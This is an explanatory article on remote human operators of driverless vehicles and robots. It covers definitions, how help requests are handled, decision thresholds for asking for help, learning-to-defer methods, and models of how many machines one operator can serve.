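# Remote human operators of autonomous vehicles and robots: when they are called in, and how well they can oversee

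## What remote operators do and how a request reaches them

A remote operator supports or controls an autonomous machine without being aboard or beside it. Companies that run driverless taxis and trucks, delivery robots, drones and uncrewed ships employ remote operators because the machines still encounter situations their software cannot resolve. The work ranges from reading a status board to steering a vehicle through traffic in another city.

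Most of the vocabulary comes from road vehicles, particularly from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard engineers usually call J3016. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from none (Level 0) to full (Level 5). An automated driving system (ADS) is the onboard hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within set conditions. This task, called the dynamic driving task in the standard, is the real-time work of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to what appears on it. It does not include choosing a destination.

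The set conditions make up the operational design domain, which covers the places, speeds, weather and other circumstances for which the developer built the system. For example, a domain might be the mapped streets of a single city, by day and night, without snow. A Level 4 system drives within its domain with nobody at the wheel, so it must be able to stop the vehicle itself when it cannot or should not continue. It does this by performing a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to rest in a minimal risk condition. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) defines this condition as a stable, stationary state that minimises the crash risk. A taxi stopped in a traffic lane may meet this definition and still hold up an ambulance.

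People supervised distant, partly independent machines long before driverless cars existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control unmanned underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, with special attention to supervisory control. Under supervisory control, the machine acts on its own for short periods and under restricted conditions while a person monitors it and occasionally steps in, either by taking the controls or by giving it new instructions. The report is best known for a ten-step scale of automation, which runs from the human doing everything to the computer acting without consulting anyone. Two neighbouring steps in the middle describe a choice that designers of remote services still face, which is whether the machine should act when the operator doesn't reply. On one step, the computer selects an action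 and carries it out only if the person approves. On the next, it informs the person of the action it has selected and goes ahead unless the person objects in time.

### Four kinds of remote work

In remote monitoring, a person watches data from machines without affecting how they move. In remote assistance, a person gives information or advice while the automated driving system (ADS) keeps driving. The J3016 definition, quoted in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), describes assistance as "event-driven" and limits its purpose to letting a trip continue when the ADS cannot handle a situation.

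Remote driving is the real-time performance of part or all of the driving task from a distance. An EU-funded glossary entry, FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), reproduces the J3016 wording and its notes. According to those notes, the remote driver has authority to overrule the automated driving system (ADS), and remote driving does not count as driving automation. In a variant called shared control, the vehicle's software compares the driver's inputs with safety goals such as avoiding a collision, and an emergency braking system can override those inputs.

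Wolf and colleagues add a fourth kind, remote intervention, in which the operator overrides the vehicle with a single act, without driving it: ordering a stop, clearing a stationary vehicle to continue, switching off the ADS, or sounding the horn. These acts take little time, and someone overseeing a whole fleet could in principle perform them, but Wolf and colleagues doubt that a person watching many vehicles would understand any one of them well enough.

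Sources use the terms for remote operation differently. Proposed text for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* applies "remote intervention" to support during which the ADS performs the entire driving task, which is close to what others call assistance. BSI (2023), the British standards body, counts a person as driving remotely even if they only monitor the road "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention". Under that definition, someone who watches one car with a finger over a stop button is a remote driver, whereas in the scheme of Wolf and colleagues that person is monitoring, and intervenes only on pressing the button. Any count of "remote drivers" therefore depends on the definition used.

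### Where the human input enters the vehicle

Shi and colleagues, a German group from research institutes, universities and industry, try to draw the main boundary, between remote assistance and remote driving, by where the vehicle processes human input. They divide driving software into three stages. At the Sense stage, the software locates the vehicle, identifies surrounding objects and predicts where they will go. At the Plan stage, it picks a behaviour such as waiting or overtaking, then a collision-free path, then the speeds along that path. At the Act stage, it turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake. Human input counts as remote assistance if the vehicle processes it only at Sense or Plan, and as remote driving if it acts directly on the controllers or actuators at Act.

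Whether a remote operator is driving or assisting depends on how the vehicle uses their input, not on the equipment at their desk. Shi and colleagues imagine a vehicle that has detected something ahead, perhaps only a shadow, and needs to know whether it can drive over it. The operator uses a steering wheel and pedals to show that a driver would carry straight on. If the software learns from this only that the way is clear, and then drives by itself, the operator has assisted. By the same reasoning, a person who controls the brakes with a mouse is driving.

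This is the clearest test available, and it suits engineers and lawyers who have to determine who was performing the driving task at a given second. But applying it requires access to the vehicle's software. A visitor to a control room cannot tell from the equipment which of the two jobs the operators are doing.

The test also doesn't show whether assistance can cause a crash. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, treats assistance as non-safety-critical, according to AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*. In its view, the vehicle remains fully responsible for safe operation, and nobody expects the assistant to notice a danger and step in. But Shi and colleagues describe a case in which an assistant tells the ADS that an area is drivable although the ADS had detected an object there. The ADS may then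 disregard the object, which makes its collision avoidance unreliable. If the assistant is wrong, the car could hit the object, even though the assistant has touched no control. Shi and colleagues therefore make continuous monitoring mandatory whenever an assistant's input takes the vehicle outside its operational design domain.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a persistent critic of the industry, calls the assistance narrative a way to "dodge accountability" for removing safety drivers too early. His *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* also mentions assistants who appear to have helped decide the colour of a traffic light. His charge about motive is hard to test, but he seems right that at least some assistance brings human judgement into decisions that safety depends on. The example of the drivable area supports this.

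### One request from start to finish

Suppose a driverless taxi turns into a two-way street and comes up behind a delivery van stopped in its lane. A solid line separates the lane from oncoming traffic. The perception software correctly labels the van as a stationary vehicle. The prediction software assigns similar probabilities to the van moving when the traffic ahead clears and to it staying because its driver is delivering a parcel. The planning software finds only one open path, which crosses the solid line.

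Any of these results can be a trigger, the condition that makes the machine request a human operator. The developer chooses how much uncertainty, and for how long, triggers a request. A low threshold produces many requests about vans that would have left within ten seconds, while a high one leaves passengers waiting behind a parked vehicle.

The developer also decides who may start the contact. In reactive assistance, the vehicle sends a request; in proactive assistance, a person sees a need and connects without being asked. Wolf and colleagues report a preference in the literature for reactive assistance, which spares people from watching vehicles that need no help. But reactive assistance cannot catch a vehicle that has misread the scene and therefore never calls. Koopman told AutoVision News that such vehicles are the danger, and that frequent calls might hurt a company's economics without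 being a safety problem. In the control centre that Wolf and colleagues design, a fleet manager looks across all vehicles for odd behaviour or readings and can send an operator to check on one.

The taxi has to wait somewhere while the request is pending. In *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, Hans and Walter (2025) argue that assistance always requires a standstill first, so the vehicle must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre and may disrupt traffic, whereas a remote driver can take over on the move if the request comes early enough. Hans works for Vay, a Berlin company that supplies remote driving, and the J3016 definition does not require a standstill. Waymo's *Fleet response* describes a car that contacts staff as it approaches roadworks and keeps reassessing the scene while it waits, and many situations resolve themselves before an answer arrives. For the taxi behind the van, the difference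 hardly matters because it has to stop anyway. Hans and Walter's objection is stronger for their own example, a long-distance truck, because stopping on a highway to ask about lane markings creates a new hazard.

The taxi's software compresses the camera footage and other sensor data and sends them over a mobile network to the control centre, where other software unpacks them for display. The time the data take to travel is the latency. The taxi also sends a question, whose form is a design choice that gets little attention. An operator can answer "Is this van parked?" quickly, but the question also determines what they look for, and a yes or no can't tell the taxi that someone is stepping out from behind the van. An open request for guidance lets the operator mention such things but takes longer to answer.

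At the control centre the request joins a queue. The experimental workstation in *Introducing ROADS* (2025) shows the operator a list of requests, with the next one visible beside the current one. Motional, a robotaxi developer, ranks requests by priority and puts those with safety implications high. Our taxi, stationary with a calm passenger, might rank low, but it should move up immediately if a fire engine turns into the street. The response time runs from request to answer and includes latency, the wait in the queue, and the time the operator takes to read and decide. The wait depends largely on staffing. The fan-out is the number of machines one operator can serve at an acceptable level of performance, and a company that raises it saves wages but lengthens queues when many machines need help at once. Koopman adds in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that the more cautious the logic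 for requesting help, the larger the surges a company must staff for.

In Wolf and colleagues' scheme, the fleet manager passes the request to a remote operator who deals with one vehicle at a time. The two roles are separate because helping one vehicle and overseeing a fleet each require a mental picture of the situation, and one person cannot hold both. A small operation may still give both jobs to the same employee. How much the operator already knows when the request arrives depends on an earlier decision about whether operators watch vehicles continuously or wait for requests. An operator who has been watching this taxi all along knows that the van pulled up a minute ago, while one who has just finished with a vehicle across town knows nothing about the street.

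The display has to make up that difference within seconds. Waymo's staff see live exterior camera footage, which they can rewind, and a three-dimensional rendering of what the car has detected. The ROADS screen shows a main camera view, the vehicle's speed, and a small drawing of the vehicle. The front or rear of the drawing lights up yellow when something is too close for the vehicle to move in that direction. These features support situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around the machine, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. Rewinding especially helps with understanding, since footage of the driver walking off with a parcel explains why the van is there better than a still image would.

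The operator concludes that the van is parked and the oncoming lane is clear. The operator can send back only what the designers allow. Hans and Walter list four established forms of assistance. Three of them appear here with remote driving, sorted by the test of Shi and colleagues.

| Answer about the van | Usual name | Stage where it enters | Who drives past the van |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The van is parked" | Perception modification | Sense | The ADS |
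| Approval of a path that the ADS has proposed | Collaborative path planning | Plan | The ADS |
| A row of points leading around the van | Waypoint guidance | Plan | The ADS |
| Steering, throttle and brake commands | Remote driving | Act | The remote operator |

In trajectory guidance, the fourth form of assistance, the operator sets out the course in more detail. This remains assistance only as long as the vehicle's planning software still processes the operator's trajectory. If the controller follows the trajectory directly, it counts as remote driving under Shi and colleagues' test.

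The first answer in the table is advice, and only the last is a command in the full sense. The second is an approval, which is the quickest to give and the most open to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Setting waypoints takes more effort because the operator must work out a route. On the ROADS workstation, the operator places waypoints with mouse clicks and holds down a key to snap them to the middle of a lane. The software rejects any point that would create a turn of 90 degrees or sharper.

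Before the taxi moves, the ADS checks the operator's answer against its own current data. The ADS may replan the path or reject it, and German law requires that the vehicle be able to refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger someone. The check protects against an answer that is out of date, for instance because a cyclist has entered the oncoming lane since the operator last looked. It protects less well against an answer that changes the ADS's model of the scene, because the ADS then checks the path against the altered model.

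The taxi pulls out, passes the van and returns to its lane. Wolf and colleagues use crossing a solid line as their example of temporarily extending the operational design domain, and they require the operator to watch until the vehicle is back inside that domain. Remote driving also requires a separate step to return control to the vehicle. Experts consulted for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) wanted the vehicle to tell the remote driver that self-driving is available again, and the driver to keep monitoring until both sides disconnect.

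If no answer comes, because the network drops or every operator is busy, the vehicle in Wolf and colleagues' state diagram remains in its minimal risk condition. This is the approval step on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and it is clearly the right default for a taxi stopped behind a van. The lane stays blocked while the vehicle waits, and a field operator may eventually have to go out and move it by hand. The same rule cannot apply unchanged to remote driving, because a connection lost halfway past the van leaves the taxi in the oncoming lane with no driver. The vehicle therefore needs an onboard function that brings it to a safe stop unaided. Wolf and colleagues leave the maximum waiting time to be set through practical tests.

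The last step is to log the request. A useful log records the trigger, the images the operator saw, the answer, the result of the onboard check and the time of each. Investigators need it after a crash, and German rules require the supervisor to examine the cause of a minimal risk manoeuvre before the vehicle leaves that state. Developers also want it as training data, which is how Motional uses its assistance sessions. A hasty approval that nobody reviews can then become a training example for the next version of the software.

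### The tasks that automation leaves over

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the position of such an operator in chemical plants and cockpits. It argued that a designer who regards people as unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tasks are an arbitrary collection of hard cases, and the easy cases that used to keep the operator in practice are gone. Manual skill fades without use, and so does the ability to recall how the process behaves. A formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may therefore take over as a beginner, when something has already gone wrong.

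Operators cannot reliably catch problems by watching continuously. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. She concluded that alarms must do the monitoring, and then asked who would notice if an alarm failed. Forty years later, remote operation has the same problem when a vehicle needs help but does not request it.

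Request-based assistance avoids the vigilance problem because operators don't have to watch an uneventful screen. But it worsens another problem she identified, which is that operators who must act quickly without preparation act on minimal information. Plant operators, she noted, came to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, while a remote assistant gets only a few seconds of video.

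Bainbridge qualified her argument in two ways that weaken it for road vehicles. She recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and causes little loss, and a taxi that can stop behind a van is much closer to that case than an aircraft in flight. She also granted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice. An assistant who helps vehicles past dozens of parked vans in a shift will be good at it. But as the software learns to handle parked vans alone, operators lose that practice, and the requests they still get are rarer and stranger. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

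The industry has begun to write guidance on this. In August, AVSC (2026) issued a best practice for training, qualifying and assessing remote assistants. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) are wary of such remedies. *The ironies of 'human factors'* extends Bainbridge's idea of irony, a solution that makes its problem worse, to the human factors discipline's own reliance on training and procedures. Bainbridge had noticed one such case in the plants, where companies trained operators to follow instructions and then kept them on to supply the intelligence that the instructions lacked.

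## Models of when a machine should ask for help

A short calculation shows when the taxi behind the delivery van should wait for a person's decision rather than act on its own.

Let *p* be the chance of an error if the machine proceeds alone, and *q* the chance of an error after it asks, for instance because the operator misreads the scene. *L* is the loss from an error, and *d* is the cost of the delay in the same units. Proceeding alone has an expected cost of *pL*. Asking has an expected cost of *qL* + *d*, because the delay occurs whether the answer is right or wrong. Asking pays when *pL* is greater than *qL* + *d*, and dividing both sides by *L* gives the asking threshold:

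*p* > *q* + *d*/*L*

As an illustration, suppose an error is 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary wait, so that *L* = 1000 and *d* = 1, and operators get two answers in a thousand wrong, so that *q* = 0.002. The threshold is then 0.002 + 1/1000 = 0.003. A taxi with a 1 per cent chance of error should ask, because the expected loss is 10 if it proceeds and 3 if it asks. With a 0.1 per cent chance of error, it should drive on. The example shows how low the threshold can fall when errors are much worse than waits. The next table keeps *L* at 1000 and varies the other two quantities.

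| Control room | *q* | *d* | Threshold for *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested operator, short queue | 0.002 | 1 | 0.003 |
| Tired operator, short queue | 0.010 | 1 | 0.011 |
| Rested operator, long queue | 0.002 | 10 | 0.012 |
| Tired operator, long queue | 0.010 | 10 | 0.020 |

A machine should therefore ask less often when the operator is tired or the queue is long, but this only limits the rise in expected loss. Consider a scene with *p* = 0.008. With a rested operator and a short queue, the machine asks, with an expected loss of 3. With a tired operator, asking would raise the expected loss to 11, so the machine proceeds alone, with an expected loss of 8. This is the better option, but the expected loss is still more than double what it was with the rested operator. To reverse the rise, the company has to bring *q* and *d* back down with shorter shifts or more staff.

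Both quantities vary, so an engineer cannot simply look them up. An operator who is almost always right about parked vans may do much worse on the unusual scenes that the software handles poorly, so *q* should describe the scene at hand. The delay depends partly on how often the fleet requests help. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris, 2024) models this feedback for posts awaiting human review.

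The value of *d* also has to include any danger from waiting. The planner in *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (2025) holds the vehicle still until the operator approves a path, which does little harm behind a van. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) discusses incidents in which first responders had to obtain remote assistance for a failing vehicle or disable its self-driving functions by hand. If stopping in a highway lane raises *d* from 1 to 50, the threshold in the first row of the table increases from 0.003 to 0.052. The vehicle would do better to ask well before it reaches the problem, while it can still drive and waiting does almost no harm.

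### Machines that are wrong and sure

The machine compares its own estimate of *p* with the threshold, so the rule works only if the estimate is calibrated, meaning that about 1 per cent of the scenes it rates at a 1 per cent chance of error actually go wrong. If the software mistakes a closed lane for an open one and estimates its chance of error at 0.0001 when the true figure is 0.3, it will not request help. Lowering the threshold from 0.003 to 0.001 would produce more requests about vans but still none about the lane, and hiring more operators would not change this. All purely reactive assistance has this limit, which may explain some robotaxi errors around closed freeway lanes and school buses.

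*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) reports an example of this overconfidence. A vision-language model, software that interprets images and text together, judged candidate movements for a robot arm. Letting an uncalibrated model pick the movement raised the success rate by 45 percentage points when the instruction for placing a cup was clear, but by only 15 points when the instruction was ambiguous, because the model confidently picked a movement when it should have asked.

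Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, describe the equivalent on the road, where a vehicle can leave its operational design domain without detecting this. It may go on driving normally, but nobody can guarantee that it could still bring itself to a safe stop if something failed.

Checking calibration at such low probabilities is also hard. A developer who observes 1,000 similar scenes without an error can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only error rates above about 0.3 per cent, which is the threshold in the example. For rare scenes, 1,000 similar cases may not exist. *HECTOR* (2026), a paper on supervising robot fleets, states that no universal metric reliably predicts whether an autonomous plan will remain sound once execution begins.

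Designers can avoid relying on the machine's own confidence by having a person watch continuously, adding an independent monitor, or writing rules that require the machine to ask for help in listed situations.

Continuous watching can catch errors that nobody foresaw, provided the watcher notices in time. It requires roughly one person per machine, and Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention still applies. Yuan and colleagues compared their robot, which asks for help, with a method in which a person watches and takes over at will. The watcher intervened in 10 per cent of steps on the cup task and 6 per cent on a block-insertion task, against 6 and 5 per cent for the robot that asked. These figures understate the watcher's workload because they leave out the time spent only watching.

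A software monitor can replace the person watching a robot. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes one for robot arms that learn from human demonstrations. It measures how far the current attempt has strayed from the closest expert demonstration and warns when the distance exceeds a threshold set from successful attempts. For each of four tasks, the researchers used 30 attempts to set the threshold and 30 more to test it. They report an average accuracy of nearly 95 per cent. On hanging a mug, however, the monitor warned in only 78 per cent of failed attempts and gave no warning in 82 per cent of successful ones, an accuracy of 80 per cent. Its accuracy on pouring marbles was 94.5 per cent. Even perfect scores on the other two tasks would bring the average only to 93.7 per cent, so the reported average probably comes from a different set of runs.

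The monitor raised a false alarm when a grasp took unusually long, and it detected one early failure only after a delay. A robot can try again to grasp a mug, but a late warning is much less useful in traffic. The monitor is also not fully independent of the control software, because it uses that software's internal representation of the camera images and so may miss the same things. A fleet-level monitor could instead compare vehicles and flag one that drives into a street where the others have been turning back.

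Any monitor for rare errors also sends operators false alarms. Suppose a machine makes a confident error in one scene in 1,000, and a monitor catches 80 per cent of these errors but also flags 1 per cent of harmless scenes. Operators would then deal with about 12 false alarms for every real one, which would tend to make them take later alarms less seriously.

Rules are the easiest remedy to build. Hans and Walter mention takeovers planned in advance for sections of a route, or times of day, where the developer does not expect automated driving to work. Such a rule does not use *p*, so overconfidence cannot prevent the request. However, it produces many unnecessary requests, and somebody has to keep the list of places and times up to date. A rule about a place needs only a map and the vehicle's position, but a rule about school buses still fails if the software does not recognise the bus.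 Fixed limits can also be unstable. With a latency limit of 250 milliseconds, an example from Brettin and colleagues, a vehicle could switch rapidly in and out of its permitted conditions when latency is close to the limit. Rules still seem the best option for hazards that a developer can name and locate.

### Learning to defer

Applying the threshold requires estimates of *p* and *q* for each scene. Learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, instead derives the decision from past cases. For each case, the developer records the correct answer and the answer a human expert gave. The developer then trains a model to choose among the ordinary answers and one extra option, passing the case to the expert. In use, the model takes whichever option scores highest.

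A model that decides when to defer to a human is hard to train directly on its errors. An error is counted whenever the chosen decision-maker, human or machine, is wrong. This count jumps between 0 and 1, but standard training methods need a quantity that changes smoothly. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, introduced a smooth substitute that raises the score for deferring in cases the expert got right. They proved that minimising this substitute also leads to the best possible rule for deferring, a property called consistency.

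Later work has mostly repaired and extended this result. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) recounts that training a limited family of models on the 2020 loss can miss a perfect rule even when the family contains one, and looks for losses without this defect. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) covers deferral to several experts. It distinguishes single-stage training, where the model learns the task and the deferral together, from two-stage training, where the task model already exists, as it does for a fleet with finished driving software.

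*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) assigns each expert a known consultation fee in addition to the loss from its errors. The best rule sends each case to the expert with the lowest expected total. If the two experts are the driving software, with no fee, and the operator, with a fee of *d*, this rule is the same as the asking threshold.

These guarantees apply in the limit of ample training data, but remote operation provides little data of the right kind. At *q* = 0.002, a developer with 10,000 answered requests would have about 20 operator errors to learn from, and would first have to find out which answers were wrong.

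### KnowNo and its successors

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for robots whose plans come from a large language model. In the paper's example, a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds E for an option not listed. The model then chooses among the five, and the probability it gives each letter serves as a confidence score. KnowNo keeps every option that scores above a cut-off. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks a person to choose.

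The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns unreliable scores into sets of answers with a guaranteed error rate. The researchers labelled the correct option in 400 example scenarios and computed, for each, 1 minus the score the model gave that option. For a permitted error rate of 15 per cent, the basic method is to sort these 400 numbers and use the 341st smallest as the cut-off, since 401 × 0.85 rounds up to 341. An option stays in the set if 1 minus its score is no larger than the cut-off. For plans with several steps, the score used for each example is the lowest that any correct step received.

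If new scenarios statistically resemble the examples, the set of options contains the correct one at least 85 per cent of the time. The model's scores do not have to be calibrated beforehand, because a worse model produces larger sets and more requests for help. GPT-3.5, for instance, triggered help requests in 86 per cent of kitchen scenarios, compared with 67 per cent for Google's PaLM 2, and still met the target.

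Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler method that adds options in order of confidence until their probabilities reach a chosen total. They ran 200 simulated trials per method in each of three settings, then tested the methods on real robots. In 50 trials of sorting toy food, both methods planned correctly 76 per cent of the time, but KnowNo asked for help at 58 per cent of steps and the simpler method at 72 per cent. The robot completed 74 per cent of the tasks with KnowNo and 38 per cent without any help. Overall, KnowNo reduced requests by 10 to 24 per cent.

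The model has two gaps when applied to remote operation. It assumes that the person always answers correctly (*q* = 0), and the user picks the permitted error rate without weighing the effects of delay. A robot that asked for help in 92 per cent of its food-sorting trials would also ask too often for a fleet with few operators.

The guarantee also holds only on average, so a permitted error rate of 15 per cent would allow a vehicle to be wrong about every school bus if school buses were rare enough. With 400 examples, tightening the rate to 0.3 per cent would make the cut-off depend on the single worst example.

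Yuan and colleagues' method extends KnowNo from written plans to actual movements, because a robot may choose the right plan and be unable to carry it out. The control software proposes ten movements, a second model predicts their results, and a vision-language model describes the results in words. The software adds "none of the above" as an option and uses conformal prediction to narrow the list. If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a spoken or written question, and if only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take control. The researchers calibrated the method on 80 scenarios and tested it on 40. Asking questions raised the success rate with ambiguous instructions by a further 15 per cent. The low intervention rates quoted earlier are partly due to the researchers counting each question as a single step of human effort. This may be fair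 for someone standing beside the robot, but a remote operator first has to understand the scene.

*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) replaces the fixed cut-off with a small network trained to recognise when the robot needs help. The robot's control software produces a movement as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model produces text. The network uses four measures of uncertainty for each token to determine whether the robot should proceed or ask. In 160 attempts under familiar conditions, with human labels for every step, it was right at 89 per cent of steps, compared with 48 per cent for conformal prediction.

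The comparison somewhat overstates the learned trigger's advantage. Karli and colleagues had set conformal prediction to miss at most 20 per cent of the steps that needed help, and it found 82 per cent of them, slightly more than the network's 78 per cent. Its weakness was that about two thirds of its requests were unnecessary.

The labels used in training also affect when a network asks for help. A network trained on step-by-step labels first asked at around step 6 of a failing attempt, while one trained only on whole attempts marked as success or failure first asked at around step 8. The network that asked earlier also interrupted successful attempts about six times as often. Every version became less reliable when the researchers moved objects or introduced new ones, which is when a robot would most need such a network.

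Recent work again includes a penalty for asking. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026), on robots that must find the object a person means, compares a KnowNo-style policy with one that plans several steps ahead and weighs the information a question would bring against the penalty for asking it. The second policy is closer to what a company needs when requests for help are waiting in a queue.

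### Allocating a few people across many robots

When more robots request help than there are operators, the system also needs a rule for which to help first. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Fleet-DAgger*, for robots that also learn from the help. At each time step, their algorithm ranks the robots by a priority score. Each free operator goes to the highest-scoring robot that has no help and stays with it for a minimum time, to prevent constant switching. The algorithm doesn't assign an operator to a robot with a score of zero, even if one is idle. The software adds the operators' corrections to its training data and updates the control policy that all robots share.

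The version that performed best ranks stuck robots first, then uncertain ones, then those at risk of getting stuck. Hoque and colleagues judged it by the return on human effort. For *N* robots and *M* people this is

(*M*/*N*) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

where the reward counts completed tasks. In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors over 10,000 time steps, the algorithm achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. On four real robot arms with two people, pushing blocks, it was ahead only by a small margin. One reason Hoque and colleagues give is that real people choose arbitrarily between equally good actions. The robot then becomes uncertain in situations where it needs no help.

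The large number comes from a simulation that leaves out most of the problems of a control room. The simulated supervisors were algorithms with perfect situation awareness and no delay in switching between robots. Early in training, the algorithm that allocates their help also deliberately leaves stuck robots idle so that supervisors can spend their time on more instructive corrections. That is sensible for simulated walking robots, but a taxi company could not leave a stranded passenger waiting for this reason.

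*ARMADA* uses its failure monitor in such a fleet. Each warning adds a request to a queue, and the next idle operator takes the oldest one. This is simpler than Fleet-DAgger's ranking but ignores urgency, so a robot about to spill marbles can wait behind one that has folded a towel badly if the towel request came first. In *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), an interface design for remote operators of road vehicles, the control centre considers both urgency, as Motional's does, and vehicle type.

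Over three rounds of use and retraining, *ARMADA* raised success rates by an average of 25.9 percentage points, more than four times the gain from an earlier method in which a person watched full-time. The share of time people spent intervening fell by 23.3 points, compared with 8.8 for the earlier method. People still had to restore the scene by hand after a spill, which a remote operator cannot do.

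*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reduces the human role further by updating a shared policy from the experience of up to 96 robots, without additional expert demonstrations. By Bainbridge's reasoning, *q* would rise for the remaining requests.

### Advice or remote driving

Once a machine requests help, the operating conditions limit which kind of help is useful. Hans and Walter compared remote assistance and remote driving for an automated truck that runs between depots, mostly on highways. They considered six layers of conditions from PEGASUS, a German research project on testing automated vehicles.

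| Conditions | Support that Hans and Walter favour | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Road layout and markings | Remote driving | A driver can cover a long stretch without markings, while an assistant can resolve only a local gap |
| Signs, signals and stations | Remote driving at complex junctions, assistance at toll and weigh stations | Stations have fixed procedures and the truck is already stationary |
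| Temporary changes such as roadworks | Remote driving | Assistance first requires a stop, which may disrupt traffic |
| Moving objects | Usually neither | There is rarely time for a handover |
| Weather | Remote driving in poor visibility, assistance for rerouting | A driver interprets unclear images better, and rerouting needs no driving |
| Network coverage | Assistance | It tolerates delays and short interruptions |

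The analysis is a useful checklist, but it covers only one type of operation and relies on reasoning without measurements. Hans and Walter "confirm" their hypotheses with the same kind of argument that produced them, and the case for remote driving suits Hans's employer. *Guiding, not Driving* says assistance is likely to be faster and safer in unusual situations, though it too would let an operator drive a vehicle that has to merge at a busy intersection. Experts consulted for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* left the choice between assistance and remote driving to the operator, so the company must equip every vehicle for both.

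Brettin and colleagues, who include Hans, have since added a condition that comes before this choice and concerns what the vehicle can do if the connection fails. If it fails halfway through a construction site, the obvious onboard fallback is the automated driving system, but that system asked for help because it was not designed for the site. Braking in a straight line is no solution either, because an earlier simulation by several members of the group found that a following car could hit the vehicle from behind.

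They therefore propose that a company use remote support, of either kind, only where the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition without the connection, preferably with a dedicated onboard system. This limits the common claim that remote operators can extend a vehicle's domain to wherever its software fails. It also makes *q* larger, because *q* must cover both the operator's mistakes and the chance that the link fails during the manoeuvre and the vehicle cannot stop safely.

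## Models of how many machines one person can serve

The threshold for asking an operator for help includes a penalty for delay, which depends on how many machines share that operator. The simplest estimate of how many machines one person can manage comes from research on people guiding small teams of ground robots.

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich use two quantities to estimate how many machines one person can serve. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine keeps performing acceptably after its operator turns to something else. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to restore acceptable performance. They call interaction time "interaction effort" because most of it is usually thinking.

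Each machine goes through a repeating cycle of length NT + IT and occupies the operator for IT of it, so its share of the operator's time is IT/(NT + IT). The operator can take on machines until these shares add up to 1, which gives the fan-out:

FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a taxi drives for 20 minutes between requests and each request takes the operator 30 seconds. The fan-out is then 1,200/30 + 1 = 41. The operator helps each taxi in turn and returns to the first after 41 × 30 = 1,230 seconds, just as it needs help again.

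One person can serve far fewer vehicles in remote driving, because the driver stays with the vehicle for the whole trip. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) includes a scenario in which 125 remote drivers replace 250 truck drivers, which is possible because trucks stand idle between trips. In the formula, two trucks per person means that neglect time equals interaction time.

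A longer neglect time is not always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can be left alone for longer if it moves more slowly. Detailed instructions can also keep a robot going for longer, but the operator may need so much time to write them that fan-out falls. Remote assistants face the same trade-off when they choose between approving one short path and drawing a long series of waypoints.

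Interaction time is also hard to measure, because a log of mouse clicks doesn't show when the operator began thinking about a robot. Olsen and Goodrich therefore suggest measuring fan-out directly. Researchers can add robots until performance stops improving, or give a person more robots than they can use and count at intervals how many are working effectively. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood work backward from fan-out to calculate interaction effort. If an operator could keep only 11 of our taxis going, the interaction time would be 1,200/10 = 120 seconds, even if the log recorded 30 seconds of activity per request.

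### Adding the time machines spend waiting

The figure of 41 holds only if the taxis ask for help one after another, without overlap. If driving and handling times instead vary randomly around the same averages (following exponential distributions), some requests overlap. An operator with 41 taxis is then busy 90 per cent of the time, and a taxi waits an average of 2 minutes and 20 seconds per request before the operator starts helping it. With eight taxis, the average wait is 6 seconds.

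Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting time (WT) to the formula:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

Cummings and Mitchell divide a machine's waiting time into the time it spends in the queue while the operator deals with other machines and the time it needs help without the operator noticing. They attribute the second part to a loss of situation awareness. Interaction time includes the time an operator takes to regain a picture of the scene after switching machines, which they could not measure separately.

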